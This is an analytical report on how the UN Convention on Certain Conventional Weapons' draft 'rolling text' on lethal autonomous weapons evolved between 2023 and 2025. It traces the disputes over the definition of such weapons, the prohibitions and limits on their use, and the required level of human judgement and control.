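# How the UN rolling text on lethal autonomous weapons evolved, 2023–2025

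## What the rolling text is and how it was drafted

The rolling text is a draft set of rules for lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which are roughly weapons that select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador in Geneva, introduced the first version in July 2024. The text is called "rolling" because he kept revising it as states commented. It collects "elements" that a later agreement might contain and is not itself a treaty. When the last version of 2025 came out on 18 December, no state had committed itself to any of the elements.

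The work took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects. The convention contains general provisions, and its five protocols cover particular kinds of weapon, such as mines and booby-traps. It is attractive as a forum mainly because of its membership. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, in den Bosch's May 2025 briefing to UN members, counts 128 High Contracting Parties (states that have joined), including all the major military powers. In 2016 those parties created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS, which started work in 2017. Any party may send a delegation, and *Chair’s summary* (in den Bosch, 2024) records that 75 did in August 2024. Other states, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and campaign groups attend as observers.

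The draft refers throughout to international humanitarian law (IHL), the rules on conduct in armed conflict, and repeatedly names three of those rules. Distinction means that attackers may aim only at military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the attacker expects civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. Precautions in attack requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what they feasibly can to spare civilians, beginning with verifying that the target is military. Autonomy makes this verification difficult, because someone who launches a weapon that finds its own targets may not know which object it will hit, or when. The ICRC holds that humans must complete the verification before launch. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a legal study from the University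 of Exeter, argues that nobody can complete it then, because the duty applies to the particular object the weapon ends up attacking.

### The mandate and the consensus rule

In November 2023 the parties asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". In den Bosch called this mandate a "carefully crafted formula". It left open whether the instrument would be a binding sixth protocol to the convention, which a number of delegations wanted, or something with no legal force. The group's job was to gather elements, not to negotiate the instrument. Ireland and Pakistan both reminded the room of this in March 2025, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2025), an automatic transcript of the session's opening. They said delegations should therefore keep options open and let later negotiators narrow them down.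 The group had to report to the convention's Seventh Review Conference at the end of 2026, and preferably to finish before the end of 2025, but it missed the earlier date.

It also had to formulate the elements by consensus. There is no vote, and in practice one determined delegation can keep a sentence out. In August 2024, for example, Russia opposed a paragraph on the predictability of weapons' effects, said that consensus was unlikely, and proposed deleting the paragraph. Varella (2024), who reported the exchange for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, describes in *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW* a forum "where consensus is interpreted as a veto power". In den Bosch defended the slow process, saying he would rather take extra time and keep everybody on board than have a quick fix with little support among the militarily significant states.

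Because there are no votes, there is also no count of how many delegations held each position. The chair's summaries attribute positions to "some delegations" or "many delegations" without naming them, so readers have to consult transcripts and campaigners' reports to learn which delegations wanted what.

In den Bosch described the rolling text as his "best guess" at what a set of elements could look like, yet the draft opens with the claim that the group "provisionally found consensus on the following formulations". That claim appears in the December version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), but it was already in the July 2024 version, before delegates had discussed that text in session. The campaign group Article 36 reproduced the July version in its *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024). The sentence was most likely one the chair hoped the group would eventually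 adopt. Sari calls the wording of 28 August 2024 the group's "first provisional consensus characterization", which is too generous, because two days later delegations were asking to go back to a different version.

### The versions

The first version drew on a session in March 2024, written replies to the chair's questions, and online consultations in May and June. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 2* recounts that on 7 May states compared two descriptions of LAWS. One was a weapon system that can "select and engage a target without human intervention". The other was a "fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that operates without any involvement of the operator. This second class is far smaller and may be empty. The first description had more support, and the July text followed it.

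From then on In den Bosch followed a fairly steady routine. He put the text on a screen, took comments, sometimes issued redrafts within the week, wrote a summary, consulted between sessions and circulated a new full version. From November 2024 delegates from Australia, Brazil, the Philippines and Switzerland helped him as "Friends of the Chair", and the text had five numbered parts, or boxes: the description of LAWS, the application of IHL, prohibitions and regulations, further measures, and accountability. Reaching Critical Will lists the drafts by date in *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* and *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, and Sari quotes most of the successive wordings.

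| Date | Parts revised | Description of LAWS |
|---|---|---|
| 26 July 2024 | Full text | "select and engage"; also covers weapons needing only "nominal human input" |
| 27 August 2024 | Description only | "nominal human input" still in |
| 28 August 2024 | Description only | "identify, select and engage", or support for these tasks |
| 30 August 2024 | Description only | "nominal human input" out; language new to many delegations |
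| 8 November 2024 | Full text, now in five boxes | "identify and/or select, and engage" |
| 5 March 2025 | Boxes I and II | Redraft during the session |
| 6 March 2025 | Box III | Not part of this revision |
| 12 May 2025 | Full text | "select and engage"; "lethal" defined |
| 3 September 2025 | Box I | "select and engage"; definition of "lethal" deleted |
| 4 September 2025 | Box I, further suggestions | By the next day: "identify, select and engage", with a definition of identification |
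| 18 December 2025 | Full text | "identify, select, and engage"; definition of identification deleted |

The November 2024 text circulates under two dates, 8 and 26 November, but there was only one text, and the earlier date is right. Reaching Critical Will gives a different date in each of its two lists. Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’* (2025) uses the later date but links to a UN file whose name includes "as of 8 November 2024". The convention's parties were scheduled to meet on 13–15 November, according to Reaching Critical Will's *2024 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties*, and a few delegations at that meeting were already thanking the chair for the revised version, according to its *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4*. Someone may have posted or recirculated the file on the 26th.

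### Four drafts in a week

Delegates fought most persistently over the description of what counts as a LAWS. The group calls it a "working characterisation", which commits states to less than a legal definition would. The July text described a LAWS as any weapon that, once switched on, "can select and engage a target" without further involvement from a human operator. This wording should have been uncontroversial, since the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons uses nearly the same words, the ICRC's definition is close to both, and a majority of delegations found the sentence broadly agreeable.

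A second sentence extended the description to weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation". It addressed the concern that someone could build a weapon that needs a human only for a token button press, and then claim that a human had been involved. Some delegations found "nominal" too ambiguous or wanted to address the issue elsewhere in the text. Others thought that omitting the sentence would leave a loophole.

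When the group met on 26 August 2024, China, Russia, Türkiye and the United States treated the characterisation as essential to any progress. By Friday afternoon it had been through four versions, counting the July original. Varella describes the fourth as long and confusing, and it no longer included "nominal human input". The word "military" had also been added during the drafting, although Australia, Brazil, Costa Rica, Cuba and Panama objected. Costa Rica complained that each new draft tied autonomous weapons more closely to the battlefield, even though states could also use them outside armed conflict.

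Panama objected that the fourth draft contained language nobody had raised in plenary and kept wording several delegations had opposed the day before. Panama and Costa Rica said they had been left out of the chair's consultations despite being active in the group. The ICRC's delegate lamented that most delegations "did not get to see exactly how this sausage was made".

Varella campaigns for a treaty, which may have influenced her verdict that each version was significantly weaker than the last. The procedural complaint is better supported, because in den Bosch himself recorded that several delegations were seeing the text for the first time and were unsure where some of the language came from, and that a number of them preferred to go back to the version of 27 August. He also recorded that other delegations saw the new wording as the result of attempts at compromise, made with a better understanding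 of one another's positions.

Both accounts are probably accurate. Private consultation is an ordinary way to find out what a reluctant government will accept. Under a consensus rule, though, it moves the draft towards the position of the most reluctant government, and delegations that were not consulted see only the result. Panama's delegate told the chair that he could not just "give preference to one very small group of states over the rest".

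Delegates also disagreed that week over "agreed language", wording the group had already adopted by consensus in earlier reports. India, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep to it, and the Russian and American delegates pointed to the effort it had taken. Pakistan replied that the group could have readopted old conclusions on the first day and would not have needed a three-year mandate to do so. Austria recalled that delegates had made some of the compromises behind that language "in a room deprived of oxygen", very late and under time pressure.

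### "Lethal"

In August, states also failed to agree on whether to keep the word "lethal" in "lethal autonomous weapon system". Austria, Brazil, Canada, New Zealand and Switzerland were among those who opposed it. Opponents argued that IHL has no category of "lethal" weapons, that whether a weapon kills depends on how someone uses it, and that the law protects people from excessive injury as well as from death.

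Delegations that wanted to keep the word "lethal" pointed out that it appears in the group's mandate. They also wanted it to exclude defensive systems from any ban. Israel added that covering non-lethal force would extend the talks to law enforcement, which is outside the convention's remit, and China and India made similar remarks. Austria saw the connection to law enforcement as a reason to drop the word, arguing that such systems will appear in all kinds of contexts and that other bodies of law, including human rights law, should apply to them.

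The point about defensive systems is weaker than it looks. The Phalanx, a radar-guided naval gun in service since 1980, is clearly defensive, but Sari describes guns of this type as meant for military aircraft as well as missiles, and aircraft have crews who could be killed. The word "lethal" is therefore a poor way to separate defensive weapons from the rest. An explicit list of exclusions, which some delegations also asked for, would be better.

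In den Bosch first proposed a footnote that would count any weapon capable of causing death, injury or damage as "lethal". The group debated it at length without reaching consensus. In March 2025 he asked for a clarification that was not "another footnote", and Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Pakistan pointed to an ICRC definition that covered death, injury to people and damage to objects. A definition that broad excludes hardly any weapon, which was presumably its appeal. His May 2025 text used a much narrower one, "the capacity to cause death to a person". He removed the definition on 3 September as unnecessary.

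The December version keeps the word "lethal" without defining it. Subparagraph B adds that a LAWS still counts as one if it can also be used without loss of life, for instance to destroy objects or cause injury. The text therefore covers a weapon that could kill even when its operators send it against an empty radar station, but arguably not a weapon that is incapable of killing anyone.

### "Identify"

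Delegations argued over the verbs for longer. November's "identify and/or select, and engage" was a compromise under which a weapon qualified if it engaged a target by itself and also, by itself, identified the target, selected it, or both. The wording satisfied few people, and In den Bosch told the March 2025 session that it "continues to be a bone of contention". Türkiye preferred a cumulative list, where a weapon must perform every function to count, while Brazil and Ireland wanted to keep "and/or". Supporters of the cumulative list cited a paragraph of the group's 2019 report as authority for "and", but Sari found that the paragraph uses "or".

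In May, In den Bosch deleted "identify", reasoning that a weapon that selects a target has normally identified it already. Many delegations liked the change. Others insisted in September that identification and selection are distinct phases of targeting, and feared that the shorter wording would make it harder to distinguish LAWS from weapons outside the group's mandate. The ICRC then proposed restoring "identify" and defining it as scanning the weapon's surroundings for potential targets and matching a person or object against a profile set in advance. The December text includes "identify" but not the definition.

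Adding "identify" to "select and engage" could exclude the Harpy, an Israeli munition that attacks radars, from the definition of a LAWS. The Harpy carries a library of known hostile radar signatures. Its operators choose an area before launch, and the weapon then searches that area by itself, compares the emissions it detects with the library, and attacks a match without human confirmation. It is clearly a LAWS if the definition requires only that a weapon "select and engage" targets. If the weapon must also "identify" them, its owner can argue that people did this when they compiled the library, and that the machine only matches signals. If that argument succeeds, the Harpy falls outside Box I, and none of the limits in the later boxes applies to it.

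Subparagraph A of the December text is meant to block this: a weapon can still fit the description even if "a human operator sets the parameters of the target(s)". Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that in den Bosch presented the subparagraph to observers in January as a remedy for the narrowing effect of "identify", and that a few of them thought it inadequate.

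They had a point. A modified Harpy could require its crew to tap a screen to confirm each detected signal as an enemy radar, then choose among the confirmed radars and attack. It would still be a LAWS under November's "and/or", since it selects and engages. Under December's three verbs, its owner could argue that it is not a LAWS because a human identifies the targets, and subparagraph A, which concerns parameters, does not clearly rule out that argument. The screen tap raises the same problem as the token button press of July 2024, but at an earlier stage of the attack. Brazil had warned in March of this kind of "perfunctory human involvement".

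At least some of the states that wanted a narrower description had reasons beyond creating loopholes. Homing missiles, which armed forces have used lawfully for decades, also detect and track things after launch, so a description broad enough to cover every Harpy variant might cover them too. Sari proposes returning to "select and engage", reading selection as including identification, and asking which targeting tasks people perform before launch and which they hand to the machine. That seems the better test, because any list of verbs invites an argument about who performed each one. It is also close to what in den Bosch had in May 2025 but could not keep.

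Smaller terms also changed between drafts. In August 2024, replacing "operator" with "user" had considerable support, on the ground that an operator might itself be another system. "User" had been adopted by November, but "operator" was back by December 2025. The November text also described a LAWS as "an integrated combination" of weapons and components. Article 36 feared this could imply a single physical unit and so exclude, for example, a sensor on one drone that directs a warhead on another. The December wording is "functionally integrated".

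### What became of the text

Drafting continued in 2026, with a session in March, a new version on 5 June and a final report in September that Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls heavily watered down. The Review Conference ended early on 21 November with a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The conference's president, Julien Thoni, told reporters that the work should take two years (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026), and experts are to report back in 2028. The decision does not mention a legally binding instrument, although a clear majority had earlier backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Russia refused the word "negotiate" and reportedly also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions", while the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.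 Two EU diplomats said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye also resisted binding rules, according to Stanciuc (2026), *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, which draws on reporting by Politico.

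## How the prohibitions and the limits on use changed

Box III of the rolling text takes what delegates call a two-tier approach, prohibiting some LAWS and restricting how armed forces may use the rest. According to the United Nations' *2nd Meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript from March 2025, the ICRC's delegate used this structure to argue for a broad description of LAWS in Box I. A weapon that fits the description is not banned for that reason alone, so a broad description restricts states less than it might seem to.

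The group had begun to develop both tiers before in den Bosch became chair. Its 2023 report, adopted by consensus, ruled out using autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL. It also recommended that states, where necessary, limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and train the operators. The July 2024 draft turned these recommendations into requirements and added others. By December 2025 most of the requirements were recommendations again, although in den Bosch had added some restrictions that the July 2024 draft lacked.

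The evidence for the versions in between is less direct. Article 36 quoted parts of the November 2024 text in a briefing, and *Unpacking the Notion of “Meaningful Human Control”* (Braga de Sousa, 2025), a master's thesis at the NOVA School of Law in Lisbon, paraphrased the May 2025 text. The middle columns below therefore show the subjects those drafts covered more reliably than their exact words. A dash means that these accounts do not mention the point.

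| Clause | July 2024 | November 2024 | May 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAWS that cannot comply with IHL | Prohibited | — | Inherently unlawful systems prohibited | Use prohibited |
| Effects of an attack | "anticipated and controlled" | — | Anticipated or controlled | "anticipated and limited" |
| Predictability | "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" | All four terms | Predictability and traceability | Clause gone |
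| Making and keeping unlawful LAWS | No separate clause | — | States encouraged not to develop, produce or transfer them | States "shall refrain", with an exception |
| Force of the limits on use | "must" | — | Discretionary | "should" |
| Scope of an operation | Target types, duration, area, scale, number of engagements | Target types, duration, area, scale | — | As in July |
| Deactivation | By a human operator, and/or self-destruction or similar | — | Deactivation or self-neutralisation | "in a timely manner", and/or self-destruction or similar |
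| Changes the system makes to its mission | None without "appropriate control and human judgement" | None without human control | Restricted, as are learning functions | No significant ones without "human intervention" |
| Military objects only | No clause | Objects that are military by nature | — | "military objects", within a "defined perimeter" |

The table omits one prohibition, on LAWS that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. The November text still included it, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, but the December text does not.

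### Weapons that nobody can use lawfully

The July text prohibited "LAWS that cannot be used in compliance with IHL". Read literally, this covers only weapons that would be unlawful everywhere, and almost any weapon is lawful in some setting. For example, a drone that attacks every large vehicle it detects would plainly be unlawful over a motorway, but it might be lawful against a column of tanks in an empty desert.

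It did, however, apply to the weapons themselves as well as their use, so it arguably covered making and owning them. In the December text, paragraph 1 prohibits using such weapons, and paragraph 4 separately provides that states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" them. That is firmer than the May text, which only encouraged states not to develop, produce or transfer them, but the list no longer includes "develop". Development appears only in paragraph 8, under which states must take the prohibitions "into account" in design and development, so a government could argue that a research programme is allowed until manufacturing begins.

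Paragraph 4 also makes an exception for States that retain, acquire or transfer these weapons "solely for the purposes of training and the development of countermeasures". They may have only the minimum quantity they need and must destroy them afterwards.

Acheson reports that several observers called this a loophole when in den Bosch presented the text to them in January 2026. He replied that he had taken it from the Convention on Cluster Munitions, a 2008 treaty banning weapons that scatter smaller bombs over an area. Others answered that the cluster treaty created a ban and could attach exceptions to it, whereas this draft would permit keeping weapons that IHL already prohibits. One participant added that in den Bosch had left out the treaty's reporting and transparency obligations.

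The complaint about reporting is the stronger of the two, because without reporting, outsiders cannot check that a state holds only the minimum quantity. An army could reasonably keep a captured drone to learn how to jam it, even if nobody could lawfully fire it. The December draft also copies the word "training" from the cluster treaty without specifying what the training covers. The treaty allows training in how to detect, clear and destroy the munitions, whereas the draft's wording could include training soldiers to launch the weapon.

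"Acquisition" is also imprecise. Since the paragraph's first sentence treats manufacturing as a form of acquisition, a state could claim that the exception lets it build new unlawful weapons for its exercises. Limiting the exception to captured or existing weapons, and requiring an annual report, would remove most of these problems.

In den Bosch may have removed the exception later. According to a United Nations transcript, Australia accepted the paragraph, by then numbered 34, during the group's second session of 2026 on the basis that future negotiators would settle "relevant exceptions regarding countermeasures". Australia would probably not have said this if the paragraph still contained such an exception.

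### "Controlled", "limited" and "predictable"

A second prohibition has more effect than the first because it depends on the circumstances of each use. Under the July 2024 text, states were not to deploy or use LAWS if the effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and controlled". The advocacy group Article 36 traced the idea to draft articles that Australia and other states had submitted in 2023. Reaching Critical Will lists Britain and the United States among the sponsors of the 2025 draft articles, so the prohibition was not just a campaigners' demand.

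The December text uses the phrase "anticipated and limited". Braga de Sousa's paraphrase of the May version still uses "controlled", so the change probably came in the last revision of the year. "Limited" is closer to existing law: the ICRC (2026) describes IHL as prohibiting weapons "whose effects cannot be limited as required". It is also easier to satisfy, because a crew can limit a weapon's effects before launch by giving it a small warhead, an hour's fuel and a fixed search area, and then have no further influence over it. "Controlled" suggests that someone can still change the effects after launch, although a government could argue that limits set in advance are a form of control.

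Box III still mentions control in paragraph 7, under which states "should" ensure that those responsible for using LAWS can adequately anticipate and control the effects. In den Bosch had in effect moved control of effects from the prohibitions to the recommendations.

He also removed the clause on predictability. The July text required the effects of LAWS to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". The draft defined none of these terms, but they differ in ordinary usage. Effects are predictable if a commander can foresee them, reliable if the weapon produces them consistently, traceable if investigators can reconstruct what led to them, and explainable if someone can give the reasons for them. A weapon can easily have some of these properties and lack others. For example, trials might show that an image-recognition program labels 98 vehicles in 100 correctly. Its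 users could then predict roughly how often it will fail without knowing why it mistook a particular bus for a tank.

A later draft added that the effects should have these properties "to those responsible for their use", according to Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026). The addition was sensible because the engineers who built a weapon may understand it when the crew does not. The clause remained in some form in May 2025, and the September redrafts changed only Box I, so it must have been removed in the December revision.

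In den Bosch told observers that he had streamlined Box III to avoid duplication, which may be why he dropped the clause. "Anticipated" covers most of what "predictable" covers, but not the other three terms. Human Rights Watch asked for the whole clause back, arguing that these characteristics are essential to meaningful human control over force.

Part of the clause may still apply indirectly, because the December text prohibits "inherently indiscriminate" LAWS. The ICRC argues that some weapons work so opaquely that users cannot understand, predict or explain their output, for example because machine learning changes how they function after activation. On this reading, users lack control over the effects, which potentially makes such weapons indiscriminate by nature. Only some governments may accept that reading, and some states deny that existing law requires predictability at all.

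The loss of traceability looks the most serious. Box V of the December text requires states to have effective mechanisms for investigating possible violations, and an investigator can do little without a record of what the weapon detected and when it fired. Braga de Sousa proposes mandatory logs of sensor inputs, the software's outputs, human interventions and final engagement decisions, which would supply that record.

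The dispute continued in 2026. According to the same United Nations transcript, Australia acknowledged that some delegations still considered "predictable" and "explainable" important, and said the difficulty was partly that the terms have separate technical meanings.

### From "must" to "should"

The July 2024 draft introduced the operational limits with the words "States must". The December 2025 draft lists them as measures by which states "should" secure human judgement and control, so they are not compulsory. It introduces the list with "inter alia" ("among other things"), which means the list is not complete.

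The measures had become discretionary by May 2025, when Braga de Sousa described them that way. It is less clear whether they already were in November. Article 36 wrote then of a "positive obligation", which suggests "must", but Human Rights Watch also used "positive obligations" for the December paragraphs, one of which uses "should". Under paragraph 8, the measures "must be taken into account" in design, development and use. This restores a little force, but a government that considered a time limit for its weapon and decided against one would arguably have complied.

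The limits themselves changed less than their legal force. They work in different ways:

- **Target types.** A weapon that looks only for tanks will mistake fewer civilian objects for targets than one that looks for all military vehicles. Article 36 made this point in 2024, noting that civilian vehicles may resemble the military ones in a weapon's target profile.
- **Duration and area.** These keep the weapon near the conditions its commander assessed before launch. A road that was empty at dawn may be full of refugees by nine.
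- **Number of engagements.** A cap stops one software error from producing twenty wrong attacks.

The July text deals with these in three separate clauses. The December text combines them into one, as aspects of the "scale of the operation" that states should restrict.

In the December text, In den Bosch tightened the provision on deactivation by adding "in a timely manner", but loosened it by dropping the reference to a human operator. The timing matters because a command that arrives after impact is useless. Both versions also contain "and/or", so a weapon that its crew cannot recall would still qualify if it destroyed itself at the end of its flight. Article 36 had warned against treating such mechanisms "as a solution in themselves". Self-destruction limits how long a weapon can attack, but does not prevent a mistake earlier in its flight.

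The clause on mission parameters, the settings that determine where a weapon goes and what it attacks, weakened more. In July the system could not modify them without "appropriate control and human judgement". Under the December wording it cannot "significantly" modify them, "including through real-time machine learning", without "human intervention". Naming machine learning is useful, because a program that keeps learning in flight could change what it treats as a target without anyone altering a setting. But the draft does not define "significantly", and the weapon's owner would be the first to decide what it means. "Intervention" also requires less than "judgement", since pressing a button is an intervention. Some of the observers in den Bosch in January 2026 objected to "significantly", according to Acheson.

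In its July 2024 comments, Article 36 predicted that states would weaken the draft. States did weaken most of the operational limits, but not the text on manufacturing and stockpiling, which got its own paragraph, or the limits on the kinds of object a LAWS may attack.

### Weapons that target people

Unlike the July draft, the November 2024 draft included a measure restricting the use of LAWS to objects that are "military objectives by nature". Under IHL, an object can be a lawful target because of its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank is a military objective by nature, whereas a farmhouse becomes one through use if soldiers fire from it, and stops being one when they leave. Sensor systems can be trained to recognise a tank fairly well but would have much more trouble determining whether the farmhouse is still in military use, so the November wording suited what machines can do.

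The December text recommends restricting LAWS to "military objects", which is not the usual IHL term. A state could read it as covering a farmhouse as well as a tank.

Because people are not objects, the measure in either wording amounts to a recommendation against using LAWS to target people. Article 36 read the November clause as a response to the problems of anti-personnel systems, but thought states needed to consider them in far more depth. None of the full drafts banned these systems, and Human Rights Watch and several other observers were still asking for a ban in January 2026.

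Supporters of a ban have three main reasons. First, Article 36 quotes the ICRC as finding it "difficult to envisage" lawful use of these weapons, because whether a person is a lawful target depends on context and can change. A wounded or surrendering soldier is protected, for example, but may look to a sensor much like one who is taking cover. Second, a system trained on skewed data may misidentify some groups of people more often than others. Third, Article 36 considers it an affront to human dignity to reduce people to objects for a weapon's sensors, however accurate the sensors are.

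The United States told the March 2025 session that autonomous functions can make weapons more precise and reduce the risk to civilians. Its delegate argued that if a computer's decision on the battlefield saves lives, using the computer is more ethical than letting civilians die. In *Disarmament is Always the Smartest Choice*, Varella (2025) replies that armed forces also promoted drones as precise, and that drones have caused thousands of civilian casualties. That record is a good reason to distrust promises of precision, but it is weaker evidence about autonomy, because people piloted most of those drones and chose the targets.

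The legal argument and the American one both depend on how well machines can distinguish people, which will vary by place. This is easier on a strip of front line that civilians left months ago than in a town, although recognizing surrender remains a problem in both. These arguments support strict limits on where an army may use anti-personnel LAWS, but they support a total ban only if no such limit would work in practice. The dignity argument supports a total ban directly, and states that reject it will probably not be persuaded by error rates.

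Braga de Sousa's proposal comes close to a ban on using LAWS to kill. It would require a human operator to authorise every critical engagement in which an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. But the draft describes a LAWS as engaging its target without human intervention, so a weapon that needed authorisation each time would no longer be a LAWS.

Keeping the word "lethal" complicated this further. According to Varella, Norway warned in March 2025 that a description limited to weapons designed to kill people would cover only anti-personnel systems. Combined with the measure on military objects, such a description would have produced an instrument that covered only anti-personnel weapons but recommended using them only against objects. Subparagraph B of the December description avoids this by allowing for use against objects.

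### An illustrative case

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Suppose an army sends one to search 40 square kilometres of farmland for armoured vehicles. It carries one warhead and can fly for 90 minutes. An image-recognition program compares its camera images with a profile of tanks and armoured personnel carriers. The crew cannot contact the munition after launch. If it has found nothing after an hour, its software extends the search by two kilometres on each side. If it still finds nothing, the munition destroys itself. One vehicle in the area is an armoured ambulance, which IHL protects but which has the same hull as a personnel carrier.

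This weapon is a LAWS under both descriptions. Its crew defines the target profile, but under subparagraph A of the December text, that does not exclude it from the category. Neither version bans it outright, since an army could use it lawfully where only enemy armour is present.

The July text causes three problems for the army that owns the munition. The army would have to show that the crew can anticipate and control the effects, which is difficult without a radio link. The effects must also be adequately explainable, and the munition probably fails this requirement if nobody can work out why the program classifies a given vehicle as it does. Finally, the software changes the search area by itself, which the text prohibits without appropriate control and human judgement. The remaining limits are easier to meet. The army has restricted target types, duration and area, the single warhead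 allows at most one engagement, and self-destruction satisfies the clause on deactivation.

Under the December wording, the owner can answer all three objections. The small warhead and short flight limit the effects, explainability is no longer required, and the owner can call two extra kilometres on each side an insignificant change. The last answer is weak, because the extension could more than double the search area. A box of 5 by 8 kilometres, or 40 square kilometres, would become one of 9 by 12, or 108 square kilometres. But even if everyone agreed that the change was significant, the army would have departed only from a recommendation, because the text says "should".

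The ambulance is still a serious problem for the owner, because both texts prohibit the attack if the crew cannot anticipate its effects as IHL requires. A crew that knows about the ambulance and knows the program cannot distinguish it from a personnel carrier would struggle to defend the attack. If the crew does not know about the ambulance, much depends on how carefully it checked the area before launch and whether it could have foreseen the wider search. A ban on anti-personnel systems would not cover this munition, because it targets vehicles, even though the people inside them would die.

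## The dispute over "context-appropriate human judgement and control"

The operational limits in Box III are meant to secure a human role in the use of LAWS, which the December 2025 text calls "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Nearly everyone accepted that humans must have such a role. In den Bosch told the March 2025 session that he had heard no delegation argue against human control as such. Delegations disagreed about what the role consists of and whether to ban weapons that don't allow it.

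The group started from two separate conclusions, which Pakistan's delegate recalled on 3 March 2025, according to the United Nations transcript. The 2019 report called human judgement essential for complying with IHL, and the 2023 report reached a similar conclusion about control. The 2023 sentence did not specify that the control had to be human.

The July 2024 draft repeated both conclusions and then combined their terms in different ways. It used "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement" in the sentence on "nominal human input", "appropriate control or human judgement" in the ban, and "appropriate control and human judgement" in the duties on states. The later drafts used a single phrase, although its word order and legal effect kept changing.

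| Text | Phrase | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of 2019 and 2023 | "Human judgement" and "control", in separate conclusions | Conclusions of the group, not binding |
| July 2024 | "appropriate control or human judgement"; also with "and" | Weapons without it prohibited; states "must" ensure it |
| November 2024 | "context-appropriate human control and judgement" | Employing weapons without it prohibited |
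| May 2025 | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Prohibition probably still included |
| December 2025 | Same phrase, moved from Box II to Box III | "needed"; states "should" ensure it |

The July ban covered weapons "without control or judgement", which would normally mean weapons that lack both, so an owner could have argued that either was enough. Changing "or" to "and" in November made it easier to argue that a weapon needs both.

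### What each word was meant to secure

In August 2024 delegates disagreed mainly about whether to put "human" before "control". In den Bosch recorded that many delegations wanted the word, to keep people accountable for decisions, while others answered that the group had agreed on "control" without a qualifier. His November text included "human".

In 2026, Britain explained its objection to the word "human" in this phrase, according to the United Nations transcript of the group's last session. Its delegate said that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force may need, but that the judgement that implements the law must stay human. Israel's delegate had a different concern, that coupling the two terms encourages readers to assume continuous human control over a weapon in operation.

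The position of "human" therefore matters in practice. If a drone's software keeps it within a set area, that boundary alone could count as control under "control and human judgement", but under "human control and judgement" it counts only if a person is using it to exercise control.

Brazil gave the fullest account of why the text needs both "judgement" and "control". It described judgement as the ability of commanders, supervisors and operators to make decisions about deploying a weapon in light of doctrine, rules of engagement and training. Brazil argued that because judgement is subjective, lawful use also requires control, which it called objective. This means control over the weapon's critical functions and supervision that can correct its errors. Switzerland distinguished the terms in much the same way and called the pairing a pragmatic compromise between states that stress control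 and states that stress judgement.

Judgement and control do not always go together. A commander who studies a drone's test results, checks the map and decides to launch has exercised judgement, but has little control afterwards if nobody can recall the drone. An operator with a stop button has some control, but can exercise little judgement without knowing what the drone will treat as a target.

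The word "judgement" also suited the United States. Its Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and does not use "human control" for this standard.

"Context-appropriate" came from British policy. Britain told the March 2025 session that it had used "context-appropriate human involvement" for some years and still preferred it. Finland had preferred the same wording, and considered the qualifier necessary if the text was going to say "human control". The qualifier allows the human role to vary with factors such as the type of weapon, the surroundings and the likely presence of civilians, which Switzerland gave as examples. For example, a gun that defends a ship against missiles far out at sea would need less supervision than a drone over a town.

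The drawback is that a sliding scale has no stated minimum, so a government could decide that very little human control is appropriate in its context.

### "Meaningful human control" and the March 2025 debate

Many states and campaigners preferred "meaningful human control", which suggests a minimum level of control. In 2024 the group Article 36 said its red line was that states should prohibit systems that do not allow such control. Its comments suggest that it takes the term to require users to understand the weapon and its surroundings well enough to know what will trigger an attack, and to limit the weapon's targets, where it operates and for how long.

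Russia's delegate rejected the term "meaningful human control" in March 2025. He said it is "not a legal concept" and forces states to work out what "less than meaningful" control would be. He also called human control "an absolute rule", so his objection was to the word "meaningful". Australia found the term vague and open to differing interpretations, according to the United Nations transcript for 4 March.

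The criticism that "meaningful" is vague is fair, but "context-appropriate", which Australia accepted as a compromise, is at least as vague. An officer could not learn from either word how long a drone may fly unsupervised. The better reason for preferring "context-appropriate" was political, since governments on both sides could accept it. Britain said that its own "context-appropriate" standard was how it ensured meaningful human control. Sweden thought the phrase captured both the need for meaningful control and the need to adapt to circumstances.

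Other states also supported the phrase, to varying degrees. France thought that "human control" already included judgement but could accept both words as a compromise. Portugal took a similar view, adding that human control implies accountability and helps to overcome system failures. Sierra Leone supported the text as it stood, but if "context-appropriate" failed to win consensus, it wanted to return to a term that a group of states had recommended earlier. That term was evidently "meaningful", though the automatic transcript has "meaning".

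Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign for a treaty, also asked the group to keep the phrase. It still considered "meaningful human control" the clearest wording, but acknowledged that "context-appropriate" might be meant to say the same thing. Its priority was to keep an explicit reference to the human element, because the later boxes explain what kind of control is needed and would lose their purpose without it.

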